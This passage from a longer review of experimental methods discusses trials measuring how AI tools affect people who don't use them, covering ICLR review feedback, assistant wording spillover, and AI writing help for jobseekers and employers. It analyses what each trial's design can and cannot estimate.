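Agarwal and Sen contrast their trial with a study by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the corresponding articles in other languages as Google introduced Overviews in the United States. The study measured a publisher's traffic during a real rollout, so it includes effects that a trial of a few hundred users would miss. But nobody randomised the languages, and other events during the rollout could have affected English articles differently.

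### AI feedback for peer reviewers

At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, an AI system read draft reviews and suggested improvements. It flagged vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. The reviewers are the users, and the papers' authors are the third parties.

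Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomised in two steps. They first divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would be eligible for feedback. In the group with half eligible, they then chose the eligible reviews at random. The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of those in the control group. In 100 pairs chosen from reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Those are results for users, and the selection favours the system. The results closest to the authors were:

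| Outcome | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the authors' reply to a review, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Length of the reviewer's answer to that reply, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the reply | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as greater engagement. Longer replies may also mean more work for authors, who would write almost 200 extra words for a paper with four reviews. In their advance notice, *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (2024), the organisers promised a voluntary survey of authors after the decisions. The answers would measure more directly whether authors were better off.

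The acceptance rates don't estimate τ. They compare papers that had no eligible reviews with papers that had at least one, which combines the half group with the full group. The difference of 1.5 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it would imply a different effect of full deployment depending on how feedback on several reviews combines:

| How feedback affects acceptance | Implied effect of full deployment |
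|---|---|
| One review with feedback is enough | +1.5 points |
| Each review with feedback adds the same amount | +2.0 points |
| Every review must have feedback | +3.0 points |

No such assumption is needed, because the trial already contains the two groups that τ compares. If a paper's outcome depends only on feedback to its own reviewers, the difference in acceptance rate between the full group and the empty group is an unbiased estimate of τ. Each group has a third of the papers, so every paper has a 1 in 3 chance of full treatment, however many reviews it has. If a separate coin flip decided the treatment of each review, a paper with four reviews would have a 1 in 16 chance. The trial would be analysed as a cluster trial with about 3,850 papers in each arm, which gives 80% power to detect a change of about 3 percentage points in the acceptance rate. The half group could be used to test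 whether the response is linear.

The same comparison would improve the result on authors' replies. Thakkar and colleagues compared individual reviews, but authors who spend longer answering one reviewer may have less time for another. In a paper with four reviews, an average of 7/9 of the other reviews are eligible when a given review is eligible, and 2/9 when it is not. Their comparison therefore includes only 5/9 of any effect that feedback on the other reviews has. For example, if feedback on a review lengthened the reply to it by 58 words, and feedback on all the paper's other reviews shortened that reply by 18, their comparison would give the reported increase of 48 words, but full deployment would add only 40.

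Reviewers also link papers, because someone who reviews three papers may get feedback on one and apply the lesson to the other two. If each of a paper's four reviewers has two other papers, eight further reviews can affect it. The chance that all eight are eligible, and that the paper itself is in the full group, is 1 in 768, which would leave about 15 of the 11,553 papers. ERL could use the remaining papers if the effects are additive. In a future trial, the organisers could randomise reviewers instead of papers, so that each reviewer had the same treatment for every paper.

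Acceptance is also an awkward outcome to measure, because if the conference accepts a fixed share of papers, τ is zero whatever the trial's result, as it was for the applicants competing for ten interviews. Review quality doesn't have this problem, since one author can get a better review without anyone else getting a worse one.

Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) studied the use of AI to write reviews, rather than to give feedback on them. In *The AI Review Lottery*, they concluded that AI assistance raised papers' scores and acceptance rates at ICLR 2024. AI use was not randomised across reviewers, so that conclusion depends on how well the comparison accounts for other differences between the reviews.

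### Conversations after using an assistant

An assistant could also affect outsiders by changing how its users talk to them. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two experiments on this.

In the first experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT to write replies to customer complaints. A random half used a version instructed to be warm and empathetic, and the others used a version instructed to be formal. Each participant then discussed the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. Riedl and colleagues counted the words each participant's speech shared with the version they had used, and compared this with the overlap with the other version to account for words that anyone doing the task would use. Participants shared 3.00 words per utterance with their own version and 2.79 with the other.

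The effect on users is statistically significant but small, at about one extra word in every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues don't report whether language also changed among the interviewers, the only people in the room who hadn't used the assistant. The experiment supports the idea that users carry words from the assistant into a later conversation, but it doesn't show that the other person adopts those words or that anyone is harmed as a result.

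The recordings might allow a weak test of the second step. The transcription software separated the two speakers, so an analyst could check whether interviewers used more empathetic words with participants from the empathetic group. However, the interviewers had instructions to stay neutral. An interviewer's degree would also grow during the study, because each new participant could add to the influence of earlier ones.

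In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams worked on a puzzle over video. A voice assistant gave prerecorded messages at set times, in either a human or a robotic voice, and its hints were either helpful or not. After the assistant used a term for one of the puzzle's main features, teams' use of that term rose by 6 percentage points relative to terms it hadn't just used. The rise was 15 points when the voice was human and the hints were helpful.

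Everyone on a team heard the assistant, so team members influenced one another but none was an outsider. Every team had an assistant, so the experiment had no "none treated" condition. To measure an effect on unexposed people, researchers could give the assistant to one randomly chosen member of some teams and to nobody in others, then compare the remaining members. Each remaining member would have a degree of one, so the comparison would estimate τ for that form of deployment without assuming anything about how exposures combine.

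### Writing help for jobseekers

An earlier trial involves both employers and rival applicants. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, randomised 480,948 people who joined an online job platform in June and July 2021. Half of them got software that pointed out errors and awkward phrases in their profiles. The software was not generative, so it could not write text on request.

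In the revised version, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) (van Inwegen now publishes as Wiles) analyse the 194,700 people who completed a profile and gained the platform's approval. Within a month, employers had hired 3.09% of those without the software and 3.34% of those with it. This difference is the 8% increase in the paper's abstract (confidence interval 3% to 13%), and it is an effect on users.

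Employers might be worse off if the software hid signs that a worker was careless. Employers' private ratings after each job averaged 8.63 out of 10 for workers without the software and 8.56 for those with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Employers rehired the two groups equally often. Wiles and colleagues conclude that better writing helped employers see who was suitable.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because only about one in 14 of the hired workers in the treated group got the job because of the software. If the others got the same ratings as they would have without it, the two groups' averages imply an average rating of about 7.6 for the additional workers, with a confidence interval from roughly 5.4 to 9.8. The additional workers may therefore have been better than average or much worse. Employers who hired nobody gave no rating, so the ratings don't cover everyone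 the software could have affected.

The trial has no direct evidence on rival applicants. The software led to about 240 additional hires in the treated group, and Wiles and colleagues say that their study cannot show whether other people lost those jobs. They expect the effect to be small because newcomers compete with established workers on the platform, and suggest that some displacement of established workers might even be welcome. The same hiring rates in the trial are consistent with very different effects of full deployment:

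| Who would otherwise have got the additional jobs | Effect on newcomers | Effect on established workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | About 480 more hires | None |
| Established workers | About 480 more hires | About 480 fewer hires |
| Newcomers without the software | None | None |

In the last row, the software moves jobs from one half of the newcomers to the other, so the 8% increase disappears when everyone has the software.

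The platform's records could narrow this down. They show who applied for each job and who got it, so an analyst could treat each job post as an outcome unit, link it to the newcomers who applied, and record whether an established worker was hired. If established workers are hired less often for jobs where more of the newcomer applicants happened to have the software, the software is displacing them. Because people applied after the software was assigned, it could have affected these links. It hardly changed how many applications people sent, which is reassuring, but it could still have changed which jobs they applied for. An established worker who loses one job may also take another from someone else, and only a trial that randomises whole markets would capture that.

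An even larger share of users compete with one another when everyone applies for the same job. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment that added an AI interview to the hiring process for a junior software engineer. The job drew 34,493 applications, which the researchers randomised as they arrived. If the number of places is fixed, full deployment can change only who gets hired and how well they do the work, so the employer's outcomes are better evidence of its effects than the applicants' success rates.

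Which applicants lose may matter as much as how many. In SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, Niccolò Zaccaria argues that when AI use is widespread, weaker candidates are more likely to get jobs that are too demanding for them, while stronger candidates end up in less suitable ones. The average effect across all applicants could be zero even if such mismatches were common.

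### Job posts drafted by AI

A later trial on an online job platform reversed the roles, with employers as the users and jobseekers as the third parties. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) studied 181,962 new employers who started to write a job post in June and July 2023. The platform offered a random group of them an AI-written first draft, and three-quarters of the treated posts began with one.

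Employers who received the offer were 20% more likely to publish a post and spent 40% less time writing it. Their posts attracted 5% more applications each but were 18% less likely to lead to a hire. The offer produced no more hires overall, although jobseekers sent 106,565 more applications to the treated group than to the control group. With 20% more posts and 5% more applications per post, total applications rose by about 26%. Since the number of hires stayed the same, each application was about a fifth less likely to succeed.

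Wiles and Horton suggest two reasons: the drafts made posting so easy that employers who weren't serious about hiring posted too, and they replaced details that serious employers would have written themselves. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) estimate that jobseekers' losses per post were six times the value of the time that employers saved. This ratio depends on how much an hour of a jobseeker's time is worth.

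This is the clearest evidence in these trials that an AI writing tool harmed people who didn't use it. But the difference in applications may not be the effect of full deployment. Each application belongs to one post, so the total can be traced to employers, as clicks can. If the trial treated half the employers and each post attracted applications independently, full deployment would add about 213,000 applications. If jobseekers instead have time for a fixed number of applications, the extra ones to treated posts came at the expense of other posts, and full deployment would add none.

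Other effects could appear only when most employers have the tool. Jobseekers may learn to distrust posts that sound generic, or find it harder to recognise serious employers. In the trial, they could still apply to employers who had written their own posts. A jobseeker who browses hundreds of posts is linked to hundreds of employers, so comparing jobseekers by exposure would be imprecise. If people rarely apply for jobs outside their type of work, such as translators applying for programming jobs, the platform could instead randomise the tool by type of work and measure how many applications people send for each job they get.

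### How the trials compare

None of these trials estimates τ with a variance designed for bipartite experiments. For AI Overviews, the ordinary standard error for comparing users is adequate if the assumptions behind tracing hold. The peer review trial could produce an estimate of τ from existing data. None of the trials measured what happened to recipients of abusive messages or code maintainers.

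| Trial | Randomised | Outsiders and their likely links | Reported result | Is it the deployment-wide effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 770 search users in the main comparison | Publishers, with up to millions of users each | 39.8% fewer organic clicks when an Overview appears | Nearly, for total clicks, if publishers and other users don't react |
| Feedback on reviews | 11,553 papers, then reviews within some of them | Authors, with about four reviews per paper | Replies 6% longer; 32.3% of papers accepted against 30.8% | No, but comparing the full and empty groups would estimate it |
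| Assistant's wording, individuals | 97 users | Interviewers, with one user per conversation | Users repeat 0.21 more of the assistant's words per utterance | No, the outcome is the users' own speech |
| Assistant's wording, teams | 20 teams | None, since everyone heard the assistant | Use of the assistant's terms rises by 6 points | No, every team had an assistant |
| Writing help for jobseekers | 480,948 jobseekers | Employers and rivals, linked through job applications | 8% more hires among users; employers' ratings unchanged | No, and rivals' losses are unknown |
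| AI drafts of job posts | 181,962 employers | Jobseekers, with perhaps hundreds of employers each | 106,565 more applications and no more hires | Only after scaling up, and if posts don't compete for applications |
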